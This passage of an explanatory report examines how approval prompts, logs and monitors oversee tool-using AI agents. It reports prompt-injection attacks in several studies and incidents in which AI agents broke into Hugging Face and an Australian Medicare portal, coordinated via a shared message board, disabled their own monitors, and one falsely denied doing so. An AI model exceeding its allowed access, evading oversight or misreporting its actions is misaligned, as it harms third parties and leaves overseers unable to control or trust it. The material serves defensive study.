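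Anthropic also used a model to review real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

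### Showing reviewers what an action would complete

People may also approve harmful actions because the approval prompt doesn't contain the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

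Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 20 volunteers to each interface and had each person judge six harmless and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions across the 80 volunteers. The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third also included the user's original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

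| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

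Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The tasks were different, and the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious because half of their requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably do worse with all four interfaces.

Hossain and colleagues separately tested software that could supply these summaries. It records which files each new file came from and compares the result of a proposed action with the user's restriction. They also used it as a gate that blocks an action if it finds a violation or if there is too little evidence to tell. Across 120 malicious runs per agent, the gate cut the number of runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 for a small Llama model and from 58 to 7 for a small Qwen model. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120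 harmless runs.

The gate depended on information about earlier steps. In a separate set of 80 violations that spanned several steps, the software detected 69, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. With incomplete records it detected 51, and the gate blocked so many uncertain actions that the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless runs. The volunteers always saw correct summaries, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice an incorrect one.

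This kind of tracking might work less well with a code executor. If an action reads several files and writes a new one, the software treats the new file as though it may contain material from all of them. A program that reads hundreds of files could therefore make every file it writes look sensitive, unless the harness also tracks data inside the program, as CaMeL does.

### When one approval covers a whole program

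In code mode, a user who approves the log-cleaning program before it runs approves all forty deletions without seeing the file names, unless the harness also checks the calls the program makes.

OpenClaw's *Code mode* documentation describes a way to keep those checks. OpenClaw is a harness whose experimental code mode, which is off by default, gives the model only two tools. One of them, `exec`, runs a JavaScript program, and the other, `wait`, resumes a program that has paused. An inner call works as follows:

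1. The program calls a tool, and the request leaves the sandbox as plain data.
2. OpenClaw applies the same permissions and approval policy as it would if the agent had called the tool directly.
3. If the program has to wait for an approval, OpenClaw can save its state and tell the agent that it is waiting.
4. After the user answers, the agent calls `wait`, and the program continues from where it stopped.

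Cloudflare's code mode can apply an approval policy at the same point. But pausing at every inner call makes the user answer the forty questions again, which brings back approval fatigue. It can also leave a job half done. By default, OpenClaw keeps a paused program for 15 minutes, so if a user approves twenty deletions and then goes to lunch, the program may expire with twenty files deleted and no email sent. A harness could avoid both problems by running routine inner calls under a fixed policy and showing the user a single approval request that lists all forty names.

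Inner approvals also help less if the inner tools are broad. OpenClaw's normal shell tool remains available inside a program if the company's policy allows it, and a user who approves a call to that tool has to judge a whole shell command. Even an exact command can do more than its text shows. In *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a project's own settings caused an approved `git commit` to include an extra, unintended change in 9 of 20 runs.

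The policy covers only calls that pass through the harness applying it. Codex has a separate code mode whose tools are also named `exec` and `wait`. OpenClaw's *approval and sandbox* explains that OpenClaw turns off that mode in some sessions because it doesn't treat Codex's sandbox as equivalent to its own.

### What agent logs leave out

If a reviewer approves something harmful, an investigator will need a log to find out what happened. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' recorded actions through software that checks rules such as "delete something only after someone has approved it". The recordings came from three safety benchmarks, so companies' own logs may be better or worse.

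| Benchmark | Recordings | With an explicit approval | With real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | 0 |

Without approvals, the rule about deletions flags every deletion. Five general rules of this kind caught 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo but flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Without timestamps, the software couldn't check rules such as "export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent".

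AgentDojo's agents receive one message from the user and then work alone, so better logging wouldn't have recovered any approvals. By contrast, τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, requires agents to ask before making changes. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. Useful approval records therefore require both an agent that asks for permission and a log that stores the answer.

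Extra detail made the rules more accurate. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to people who didn't appear in earlier account data caught 70.0% and flagged 24%, though there were only 25 harmless runs in the test. But an attacker can write into the history this rule relies on. One planted line that looked like an account record defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a name only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made.

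Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how many faults go undetected when checks rely only on a log of tool calls. They planted faults in 120 of 240 test runs. In some of the faulty runs, the harness lost one of the user's restrictions when it shortened the conversation to save space, and in others the agent reused an old approval after a rollback. Checks based only on tool calls detected 16.7% of the faulty runs, while checks based on fuller records detected 98.3%. Neither produced false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records could capture, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. The fuller records averaged about 500 bytes, and each typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

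### What an investigator needs

Some information is necessary whatever the interface. The log should contain the user's request, the time, the session, the agent's permissions and the outcome. If someone approved the action, the log should identify that person, the exact text they saw and how many times the harness has used the approval. The harness has to store all of this where the agent can't edit it. The remaining requirements depend on how the agent acts:

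| Interface | What the agent submitted | What the approval covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | Tool name, arguments and where the arguments came from | One call with those arguments | The tool's reply and what it changed |
| Raw shell | Full command, working folder and the contents of any scripts | The command and those versions of the scripts | Programs started, files changed and connections made |
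| Code mode | Full program and the arguments of every inner call | The whole program or particular inner calls | Each tool's reply, what the program returned and where it stopped |

Suppose the log `access.log.2` has disappeared from the server in the earlier example. With typed tools, an investigator can search for a `delete_file` call with that path, then check the earlier folder listing to see what age the agent saw. The shell command contains only a rule about age, so the investigator needs a system record of the deleted files. The command also saved a list in `/tmp/deleted.txt`, but the agent could have changed that file. In the executor with two functions, the call `delete_old_logs(min_age_days=30)` doesn't contain file names either. The function returns them, so the harness has to log return values as well as arguments.

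With code mode, the investigator also has to connect each inner call to the program that made it. OpenClaw records inner calls under their parent program. Anthropic's developer platform attaches a `caller` field to each call, which identifies the program run. With the approval information added, a record might look like this:

```
{"time": "2026-12-01T09:04:12Z",
 "session": "s-81",
 "program_run": "run-7",
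 "tool": "delete_log",
 "arguments": {"name": "access.log.37"},
 "approval": "a-19",
 "times_approval_used": 1,
 "result": "deleted"}
```

A complete record of an agent's actions may not show what caused them. Anthropic notes that if a prompt injection makes an agent send data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. To trace that call to the injection, an investigator needs the text the agent had read and the source of each of the call's arguments.

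### Stopping an agent partway

Many people gradually stop approving each action and intervene only when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic, experienced users do so about twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more. Intervening this way works only if users notice the problem in time, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in teams.

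The replayed recordings give some idea of how much time a reviewer would have. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. Their rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of them, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the rest. The early alarms typically came just one tool call before the harmful one.

With typed tools, a person may have a few seconds to react while the model writes the next call, but a program can make its next call within milliseconds. By default, OpenClaw stops a program after ten seconds, but a loop could delete forty files well before then. A person can realistically intervene between two of a program's calls only if the harness pauses the program.

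When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or ends the session if no user is present.

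## Threat analyses and incident reports

Most of the experiments so far tested attacks and mistakes that researchers had planned. Threat analyses are meant to list what else could go wrong with a design, and incident reports describe what went wrong in practice. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University published a threat analysis of code mode in February 2026, and OpenAI published a series of incident reports later that year.

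### Ordinary MCP and code mode on ten servers

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that makes MCP calls one at a time with one that writes programs to make them. They connected both agents to ten MCP servers, with 94 tools in total, for jobs such as unit conversion, scientific computing and searching Wikipedia. Three OpenAI models attempted 34 tasks, 14 of which needed two or three servers.

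Code mode used fewer tokens and less time with all three models, and the reductions grew as tasks involved more servers. The ordinary agent often took dozens of turns, while the code-mode agent usually finished after running one program. Felendler and colleagues plot the reductions in tokens and time without stating percentages, but the direction agrees with Rai's results. Code mode also had more unusually slow runs, mainly because the agent sometimes spent a long time searching for tools.

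The two agents performed about equally well, except that code mode did worse on some tasks with three servers. In those cases the program typically contained a planning mistake, such as a missing condition, that the ordinary agent might have corrected partway through.

### Sixteen classes of attack

Felendler and colleagues then listed sixteen classes of attack on code mode, grouped by stage.

| Stage | Classes | What an attacker can influence or do |
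|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | The names of files, folders and tools that the agent reads |
| Writing the program | 2 | Other text the agent reads, including error messages |
| Running the program | 3 | Tool results that end up in code or commands, sometimes in disguise |
| Returning the result | 3 | Values, formats and permission fields that the agent trusts |
| Consequences | 6 | Run code, use system functions, leak data, reach other files, exhaust resources, try to escape the sandbox |

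The last six classes cover what an attacker could do after one of the other ten had succeeded. Some of the ten also apply to typed calls, since any agent may read a misleading tool name. Felendler and colleagues conclude that code mode vastly expands the attack surface, but they didn't make a matching list for ordinary MCP, so the count of sixteen doesn't show how much larger the attack surface is.

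Their explanation of the added risk is more useful than the count. With typed calls, the model reads each tool's reply before making the next call. In code mode, a program can pass the reply straight to the next tool before the model or a reviewer has seen it. Suppose `list_logs` returned the wrong ages in the log-cleaning task. A correct program would delete the wrong files, but a model reading the list might notice that yesterday's log was listed as 40 days old.

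A program can also end up treating a reply as instructions instead of data. If it builds a shell command or database query by joining pieces of text, punctuation in one of the pieces can change what the command or query does. Programmers have known about this problem for decades and can avoid it by keeping data separate from commands, but an agent that writes a new program for every task has many chances to introduce it.

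Error messages are risky for a different reason. When a program fails, the agent reads the error and writes a new version. The message may come from the tool itself, so whoever controls the tool can show the model text just as it decides what to do next. Error messages usually explain how to fix the program, so the model normally needs to take them into account. The new program may also contain many actions, while a typed call contains one.

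### Four attacks and the defences against them

To test these ideas, Felendler and colleagues built a database server and tried one attack from each of the first four stages on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two of the attacks worked whether the agent used typed calls or code. In one, a hidden instruction made the agent list the people who couldn't open a certain door, although the user had asked for those who could. In the other, contradictory instructions in a tool's description kept the agent retrying a task indefinitely.

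The remaining attacks worked only in code mode. In one, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey, and the program used it to look up that person's doors. The program looked correct but gave the user a false answer. In the most serious attack, an instruction in an error message led the agent to create an administrator account.

It isn't clear that typed calls protect against these two attacks. Felendler and colleagues argue that an ordinary agent treats an error message only as feedback. But the agent still reads the message, and Shi and colleagues found in tests that instructions hidden in tool results can mislead agents with typed calls. Felendler and colleagues also don't explain why an ordinary agent wouldn't pass on a wrong passkey. They report that success rates were consistent across the two models but don't give the rates.

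None of the four attacks had to escape the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox wouldn't have stopped them, but giving an agent less authority might have. The user's task only required reading the database, yet the agent also had tools for adding users and granting access to doors. Without those tools, and with a read-only query tool, the agent couldn't have created the administrator account, whatever instructions the error message contained.

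Felendler and colleagues propose defences at three points. Before a program runs, software checks it for dangerous constructions, and a language model looks for hidden instructions in the names and descriptions of tools. During the run, a container restricts what the program can reach, and time limits stop runaway programs. Afterwards, another model reads the results and error messages before the agent does, and withholds any that contain instructions or don't fit the user's request.

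These defences blocked all four attacks in every trial. Felendler and colleagues didn't test them against an attacker who knew about them, and they don't report how often the defences blocked harmless work. The checks for hidden instructions also depend on language models, which an attacker may be able to mislead too. (CaMeL avoids some of this risk by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the program.)

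*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of more than 20 studies and reports on attacks against agents, treats the language model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. This assumption favours typed actions over a raw shell, because shell commands are harder for the harness to validate.

However, Dehghantanha also lists weak argument definitions among the usual conditions for attacks on tools. A typed tool that carelessly joins its arguments into a command has the same problem as a badly written program. For attacks on cloud services, the usual condition is an access token with overly broad permissions, like the GitHub token in Parkinson and colleagues' example.

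### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, several of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and some went looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified.

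According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. The agents worked in isolated containers. Depending on the task, their tools included a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI didn't intend them to have open internet access. They could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and many of them shared one credential for it.

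That credential was meant for downloading software packages, but agents could also use it to leave notes for each other in Artifactory, and from May they used the service as a message board. Artifactory had its own internet access for fetching packages, and agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI had limited the number of routes out, but one that remained allowed much more than the agents' work required. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about this kind of shared service in their principle of least common mechanism.

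The agents' activity set off several warnings before OpenAI understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What people or alarms noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
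| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and began a wider investigation |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July, after the tests had resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and more than two months after the first note on the message board.

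OpenAI kept records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and investigators later reviewed millions of runs. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It made that estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, so the monitors it had in June might have done worse.

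An earlier alarm alone also wouldn't have been enough. The alarm on 27 June led responders to the right evaluation, but the run continued anyway, so the failure was partly one of control. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Difficult tasks seem to have contributed too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In Yang and colleagues' much milder experiment with privileged tools, agents likewise turned to stronger tools mostly after ordinary ones had failed. A restriction that leaves an agent with an impossible task may give it a reason to test the restriction.

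### The Medicare data portal

OpenAI began publishing further cases in September, starting with six under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They included agents hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October, OpenAI added four cases involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose those two until months later.

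The breach of an Australian government portal shows how such a delay can arise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

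The agent had no account or password for the portal. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and could reach government websites. Information Age's account doesn't list the tools it used. An engineer listing this agent's permissions might have written only "can read public websites", but an agent that can find flaws in a server may be able to do things the server's owner never meant to allow. Internet access therefore lets a skilled agent do more than a list of its tools would suggest.

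OpenAI's records were detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done. The company later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

Nobody appears to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team found it in a review of old runs and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it the next afternoon, 11 September. By then the agency had gone twelve weeks without knowing about the flaw in its portal.

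In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access, which happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its handling of it. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, since the agent's actions were already recorded. No change to an agent's tools would fix the later delays, which came from people deciding when to report the breach and whom to tell.

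### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents doing internal coding jobs had interfered with the systems that monitored them (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It may have thought the alerts counted as messages on the company's chat app, which its instructions forbade it to send. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't removed it.

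ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial. To know the denial was false, OpenAI must have had some evidence besides the agent's account. The Korea Times' summary doesn't report who noticed either case or how soon. OpenAI published the cases 17 and 14 days after they happened, far sooner than in the Medicare case, so someone must have noticed each one within that time.

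OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or trying to avoid oversight. Either way, both agents had enough authority to change their own monitoring, which violates Anderson's requirement that the checker be tamperproof. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had started software with monitoring switched off. If whoever starts a program can choose whether it is monitored, some actions can go unchecked, even if the monitor correctly classifies every action it does check.

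A company can prevent an agent from tampering with its monitoring, without knowing the agent's motives, by keeping the monitor's settings and the alert system where the agent can't edit them. This should rarely interfere with the agent's work, but some coding jobs involve the monitoring system itself. For those, a person could approve changes to the monitor separately from the rest of the code.

### What incident reports can prove

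A single incident proves that a boundary can fail. Events in July, for example, showed that OpenAI's containers do not always keep such agents off the internet. But an incident report doesn't show how often a boundary fails. That also depends on the number of runs, since ten break-ins would be far more alarming in a thousand runs than in a billion. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, but nobody knows how many similar cases it missed.

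Reports also can't show which interface is safer unless they include how many agents use each one. Suppose 90% of a company's agents have a shell and 10% have only typed tools. If both interfaces are equally dangerous, about nine in ten incidents will still involve a shell. The Hugging Face case helps even less with this comparison because the agents had a shell, a browser and a package installer together. Counts of security flaws have the same limitation, and they also depend on how hard people look for flaws. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found 171 public advisories about bypasses of shell-approval gates between July 2025 and October 2026.

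The company that had the incident usually decides what to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning, unlike the report METR and Redwood Research published after their own investigation. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some of it. A company that publishes no incidents may have safer agents, search for incidents less carefully, or choose not to disclose what it finds.

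OpenAI ran one follow-up test that comes closer to a comparison. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. The blog post doesn't give the rates themselves, and because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the test can't show how much each contributed.
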